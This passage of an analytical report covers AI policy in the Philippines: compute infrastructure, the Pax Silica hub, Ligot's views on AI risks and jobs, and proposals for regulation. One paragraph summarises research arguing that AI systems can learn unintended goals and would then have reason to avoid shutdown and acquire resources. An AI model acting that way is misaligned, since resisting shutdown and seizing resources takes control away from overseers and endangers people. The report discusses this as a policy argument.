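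Bahuet reaches a similar conclusion for the Philippines. He thinks the country may not yet have the scale to build frontier models, and he suggests that Southeast Asian governments share computing infrastructure to lower costs and avoid duplication. The Philippines could promote the idea as chair of the regional bloc ASEAN in 2026. Bahuet does not discuss where the infrastructure would be located or who would decide which projects may use it. Cheap electricity would favour Malaysia or Vietnam. If it were built there, Philippine researchers would still depend on a foreign country, though one in which their government had some say.

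Ligot is closer to this position than his language about "data sovereignty" suggests. He did not ask for Philippine chips or a national frontier model, and he was content for foreign companies to own the data centres. He disagrees with Bahuet mainly over whether the machines must be in the Philippines. He has a good case when it comes to hospitals and banks, which need quick responses and handle private records. Researchers who need many chips for a few weeks would probably get more from a shared regional facility.

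### The New Clark City hub

The largest Philippine project of 2026 would do little to fill the gap in compute. In April the country joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. The two governments announced a 4,000-acre industrial hub at New Clark City, north of Manila. In *Philippines' AI hub push faces skills, power and jobs test* (September 2026), Hilotin reports projections of $40 billion to $70 billion in investment over 30 years and 130,000 to 190,000 direct jobs. But the head of the state agency in charge of the land has ruled out very large data centres on the site, though there may be smaller ones to serve the chip companies. The hub is planned mainly for factories and mineral processing, and it would compete for the electricity that Ligot considers too scarce and expensive.

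Control of the hub is also in dispute. Constantin (2026) reports in *US-Philippines AI hub could draw $10bn, with a 99-year lease* that in June officials were considering a 99-year lease to Washington. The Center for Environmental Concerns argues in *Pax Silica and the Cost of "Progress"* (2026) that the project would keep the Philippines supplying land, minerals and labour while foreign companies and their local partners took most of the value. Lopez (2026) reports in *AI expert urges fact-based debate on proposed Pax Silica hub* that the state agency presents the hub as a civilian project that would not draw on groundwater.

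President Trump visited Manila in November amid protests against the hub and left without a signed agreement on it. Smith (2026), in *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal*, reports that trade officials still hoped to complete a framework by the end of the year, and that opponents had asked the government to publish the draft. The White House separately announced a cloud-computing partnership that includes modernising the Philippine military's systems. Smith wants Manila to ask what Filipino suppliers will still be able to do after an investor leaves. The same question applies to the foreign data centres that Ligot hopes to attract, because rented servers leave few skills behind unless local engineers have learned to run them.

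## Which AI risks matter most in the Philippines

Ligot discusses AI risks in an interview and several short columns in Financial Adviser, a Philippine business and personal-finance site. His priorities vary from one piece to the next, and he does not appear to have published a ranked list.

### Ligot's columns from August 2025 to May 2026

In the August 2025 interview, Ligot said Filipinos were wrong to think that AI would take all the jobs. He said AI could replace or empower workers, depending on how they engaged with it. On 9 October, in *The AI Crossroads*, Ligot (2025) called the Philippine debate "lopsided" because fears of job loss, disinformation and cheating dominated it. Some roles would disappear, he argued, but AI would transform far more. Deepfakes erode trust, he wrote, but the same tools help filmmakers draft storyboards. He accepted that students hand their homework to chatbots,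 but pointed out that calculators didn't destroy mathematics. He warned most strongly about the government's reaction, because "sweeping, draconian rules" could leave Filipinos as consumers of AI rather than producers.

By 9 December 2025, Ligot was giving jobs a higher priority among AI risks. In *Stop Writing New AI Laws. Amend the Old Ones*, he wrote that labour law faced "perhaps the most urgent AI challenge", and he named displacement, biased hiring software and workplace surveillance (Ligot, 2025). On 24 March 2026, he went further in *The Clearest Way to Know If AI Will Replace You*, writing that AI could replace many outsourcing jobs, though he added that it is companies, not AI, that take jobs (Ligot, 2026).

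In the 10 April column describing his work on AI regulation, Ligot put possible job losses first, followed by systems that fail to understand "our language". He warned against both waiting too long and rushing. In May, Ligot (2026) returned to growth in *AI Skills Are Rising… But So Is Risk*. He accepted that regulating risks was important but asked for incentives to invest, because Filipinos may learn AI skills faster than local companies create jobs that use them.

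This is mostly a change of emphasis. In the October column he conceded that some jobs would be lost, and in the April one he did not predict that most would be. He was also writing for different readers, addressing the first column to investors and policymakers and using the second to thank supporters of his regulatory work.

Ligot changed his mind, or at least his account, about who decides whether a worker keeps a job. In August 2025 he said it depended on whether the worker learned to use AI, but by March 2026 he said it depended on whether a manager chose to redesign the job or eliminate it. The first account supports more training, which Ligot sells, while the second supports duties for employers, which he had already proposed in December 2025.

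### His concerns beside the International AI Safety Report

The 2026 International AI Safety Report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The table compares the report's subjects with Ligot's columns.

| Group | Subjects in the 2026 edition | What Ligot has raised |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Deepfakes, disinformation, phishing, automated hacking |
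| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems, loss of control | Systems that fail to understand local languages |
| Systemic risks | Labour markets, human autonomy | Job losses, students' reliance on AI |

The table omits several of his concerns. His December column also covered privacy, bias in hiring and the ownership of AI-assisted works, which fall under subjects that the report's 2026 edition dropped.

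Ligot's published columns and quoted remarks do not discuss weapons or loss of control, meaning AI systems that act outside anyone's direction. He came closest in December, when he suggested that the cybercrime law should cover "malicious autonomous systems", but he was writing about new methods for old crimes such as fraud. *AI risks include child porn, existential threats* (Icamina, 2025), a Philippine Star article on the first full edition, lists AI-enabled terrorism and biological threats and introduces Ligot as a panel member, but does not quote him. His silence doesn't show that he considers such dangers remote, since he writes short pieces for managers and investors and may have raised the subject in his private comments on the report's drafts.

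Ligot may have written *Peeling the Onion on AI Safety*. The article ends with a biography that resembles his but gives no name, so it is not evidence of his views. Even if he wrote it, it would not show what he thinks about deliberate misuse, because its five layers, which run from training data to human oversight, leave that out.

### Jobs changed and jobs replaced

Ligot claims that AI will transform far more jobs than it replaces, which readers can check against the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that he and others cite. In March, he explained that the IMF rates jobs by exposure, which is how much of the work AI can do, and complementarity, which is whether AI helps the worker or does the work alone. Jobs with high exposure and low complementarity are at risk, and he said they make up 14% of jobs in the Philippines.

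UNDP's *Rising with the Machines* (2025) gives two other IMF figures. A third of Filipino jobs are vulnerable to disruption by AI, and 61% have high potential for augmentation, meaning that AI would help the worker. If the 61% refers to the vulnerable third, the figures fit together:

- AI would mainly help in about 20% of all jobs (61% of a third).
- It could replace the worker in about 13% (the other 39% of that third), which is close to Ligot's 14%.
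- It would have less effect on the remaining two-thirds.

By these estimates, AI endangers two jobs for every three it improves. Ligot is right that more jobs would change than disappear, but "far more" is an exaggeration. The estimates are at least a year old, and they are based on what AI could do rather than what employers will do. Jocelle Batapa-Sigue (2026) expects augmentation to come before full automation in the Philippines, but "only if institutions intentionally shape it that way". She also notes that AI-related vacancies doubled between 2021 and 2024, which is encouraging but is little evidence of what will happen to call-centre jobs.

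The outlook for outsourcing is worse. Ferrer and Tupaz (2026), in *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, put the industry at 1.57 million workers in 2023 and 7.4% of GDP, while UNDP puts the workforce at 1.7 million. That is about one Filipino worker in thirty, so a national average can look mild even when the industry is hit hard. Ferrer and Tupaz add that the International Labour Organization (ILO) considers 89% of these jobs to be at high risk of automation, which would be about 1.4 million people.

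They don't caution that the 89% is a measure of risk, not a forecast of layoffs. The ILO published the figure in 2016, in a study of automation in Southeast Asia, and the industry then grew for years. That growth isn't very reassuring, though, because today's models can hold a conversation with an angry customer, which the software of 2016 could not do.

More recent evidence is thin. Ferrer and Tupaz cite a figure from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that AI accounted for 26% of job cuts in April 2026. They call this figure global, but the firm counts announcements by employers in the United States, who choose which reason to give. Neither they nor UNDP give a Philippine headcount for 2026. Headcounts may also be slow to show the damage, since call centres have high turnover and can shrink by not replacing people who leave. This would affect new hires first, and PIDS reported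 on a webinar where experts warned that AI threatens entry-level jobs in particular.

Ligot's October reassurance thus holds narrowly for the whole economy and is weakest for outsourcing, as he conceded in his March column. The column deserves more weight than the reassurance because it went against the interests of the outsourcing association he has worked for.

### Model risks and deployment risks

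Most of Ligot's worries come from how people and companies use AI. Orembo (2026) makes the general case for putting such harms first in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. She works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and wrote the paper after the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva.

Orembo separates model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping to make a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise when an institution uses the system on a particular population. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and an automated welfare system with no way to appeal. A model can pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still cause these harms, because the tests don't cover how a bank or welfare office uses it.

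She also argues that the usual safeguards depend on other institutions. A company's transparency report protects people only if journalists read it, a regulator has the power to act on it and courts work. Countries that cannot test imported systems must rely on evidence from elsewhere, so nobody measures the harms that occur only in those countries. She cites a finding by the UN scientific panel that machines had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides", an error that a test in English would not reveal. She proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union that would produce its own evidence.

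Ferrer and Tupaz describe a lending app that uses a model from a developer in Shanghai and wrongly refuses a borrower in the Philippines, who has no clear way to appeal. Ferrer and Tupaz also report that Senator Ronald dela Rosa and Mayor Sebastian Duterte shared a video of student interviews about the impeachment of Vice-President Sara Duterte. The video was a deepfake that did not require a frontier model to make.

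Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, take the opposite view of where attention should go. They define highly capable AI as systems that do economically valuable tasks at least as well as people, and they expected it within five to ten years. Concern about AI in general is not enough, they argue, because these systems would strike at weaknesses that many developing countries share. They give six reasons:

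1. Economies that sell cheap labour could lose their advantage.
2. Armed conflicts could become more frequent and more deadly.
3. Governments with a history of repression could watch and silence critics cheaply, and stay in power longer.
4. People who trust technology more could be easier to manipulate.
5. Systems trained mostly on Western data could push other cultures further aside.
6. Systems that pursue the wrong goals could cause mass death, or even human extinction.

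The last reason is that AI systems can learn goals nobody intended. Developers cannot yet specify exactly what they want, so they reward behaviour that looks right, and human graders sometimes approve the wrong behaviour. A capable system with unintended goals would have reason to avoid being shut down and to acquire resources, whatever its goals were. Abungu and colleagues consider deaths in the Global South from such a system especially unjust, because richer countries would have built it and taken most of the benefit.

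Not all six apply equally to the Philippines. The argument about manipulation relies on low literacy in sub-Saharan Africa, and Philippine literacy is much higher. The economic argument fits the Philippines almost exactly. Companies that moved telemarketing and IT services abroad could bring the work back and automate it, and the exporting country would lose income as well as jobs.

Abungu and colleagues also explain that domestic rules would not be enough, because people can get around a national block with a virtual private network and the computers running the models are often in other countries. They therefore want governments to work through coalitions to press AI companies and Western states now, while the systems are still being developed. They are less clear about what would make those companies listen.

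The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Orembo calls the frontier dangers legitimate, and the first five of Abungu and colleagues' reasons depend heavily on how people use AI. They disagree about what a country with few experts should have those experts work on. One advantage of Orembo's priorities is that a regulator in Manila can order a lender to explain a refusal, but has no say in how a company in California trains its models. The counterargument is that good lending rules would not protect the Philippines from the worst outcomes. Orembo also gives examples without measuring how much harm each kind of risk does, so she hasn't shown that the international agenda gives these risks the wrong weight.

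The two kinds of risk also overlap in practice. The Philippine central bank warned in a 2026 memorandum that frontier AI systems could make cyberattacks more sophisticated and easier to carry out on a large scale, as Baker McKenzie (2026) reports. The danger comes from the models' capabilities, but the amount of damage depends on each bank's defences. The memorandum encourages banks to adopt defensive AI tools and governance frameworks. A regulator responsible for one industry can therefore prepare for a risk that comes from AI models even if it has no influence over the models.

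### Amending old laws instead of writing an AI act

That memorandum resembles the "soft and domain-specific" regulation that Ligot recommended in February 2025. He admitted that the opposite approach, "hard and horizontal" regulation with binding rules for every industry, had an "undeniable" allure. That September, he warned that standards as strict as the European Union's AI Act could burden start-ups and small firms, though he thought well-designed rules could reassure investors.

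His December column turned the idea into a programme. Congress should drop its plans for a general AI act and amend four existing laws:

- The Data Privacy Act would give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions and require human involvement in serious ones, such as credit scoring.
- The Cybercrime Prevention Act would explicitly cover AI-generated content and malicious autonomous systems.
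- The Intellectual Property Code would settle who owns works made with AI's help.
- The Labor Code would require human review of hiring and firing recommendations, limit surveillance, and oblige employers who automate jobs to retrain workers.

This programme is still domain-specific, but between February and December Ligot moved towards binding rules, at least in these four fields. He complained that the privacy commission's advice on AI lacked legal force and wanted to turn it into "enforceable rights and obligations".

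Two of his amendments have problems. He criticised the cybercrime law because its online libel provisions had been used against journalists, yet he would extend the same law to AI-generated content without first fixing those provisions. His retraining duty would not cover Philippine call centre workers who lose their work because an American client cancels a contract and automates the work itself, since the call centre would not have automated anything.

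Like Ligot, Ferrer and Tupaz dislike the pending bills, but for a different reason. Most of the House bills copy the European act, including its special duties for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Philippines has no developers of such models, so those duties would apply to nobody it can regulate. This weakens Ligot's fear for start-ups, since those duties wouldn't apply to them, though other parts of the bills could still burden them.

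Ligot would update laws one at a time, while Ferrer and Tupaz would base a company's duties on what it is doing at each point. A lender would have to disclose its use of AI when it scores a borrower, submit to an audit when it supplies its model to a bank, and explain its decision when it refuses a loan. Ligot's privacy amendment would cover the explanation but not the audit. Both plans rely on existing agencies, and Ferrer and Tupaz want legislation to give those agencies clear authority over AI in their own fields.

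Other critics doubt that agencies can manage this separately. Fulcrum warns of overlapping mandates, noting that the election commission banned deepfakes made for disinformation in the 2025 campaign while the DICT was preparing a similar directive. Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan (2026) similarly argue in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* that ASEAN's voluntary guidelines give governments flexibility but leave people with different protection in different countries. Orembo's argument about surroundings also applies here. Nonbinding guidance can work in banking because the central bank has other powers over the same banks, but many employers that use hiring software have no such supervisor.

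Ligot's warning that the Philippines could become a nation of consumers is the weakest part of his case for light rules. The country already imports and consumes AI, as Tupaz pointed out, and this happened without an AI act. Ligot himself says that expensive electricity and a lack of data centres hold back Philippine developers, and light rules would not fix either problem.

### Executive Order 131

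In October 2025 Ligot predicted that regulatory choices over the next 12 to 18 months would decide whether the Philippines became a hub for AI industries. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. made one of those choices on 12 November 2026, when he signed Executive Order 131. The order adopts a national framework for AI governance and creates a National Artificial Intelligence Council that reports to the president, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026). The framework covers ethics and principles, standards and assurance, a "risk-based policy toolkit", and the resources needed to carry it out.

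The executive order only partly matches Ligot's preferences. It avoids the general AI act he opposed, but its single framework for all sectors is closer to the horizontal approach than to his. An executive order cannot amend a statute, so the right to an explanation and the retraining duty still need an act of Congress.

The council does more to address the complaint about scattered agencies. Ferrer and Tupaz had suggested in June that an executive order could get agencies to coordinate their risk assessments before any law passed. The Executive Secretary chairs the council and the economic planning secretary is vice-chair, so the DICT, which had wanted AI governance for itself, holds neither post. The president's control over the executive departments should help the council bring the labour and technology departments together. The council will have less power over the election commission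 and the central bank, because the constitution makes both independent.

Ferrer and Tupaz had also objected that the AI council in several of the pending bills would only advise on policy, not enforce rules. The new council's stated task is to coordinate the framework's implementation. A borrower wrongly refused a loan would still depend on the central bank or the privacy commission, and on their powers under existing law.
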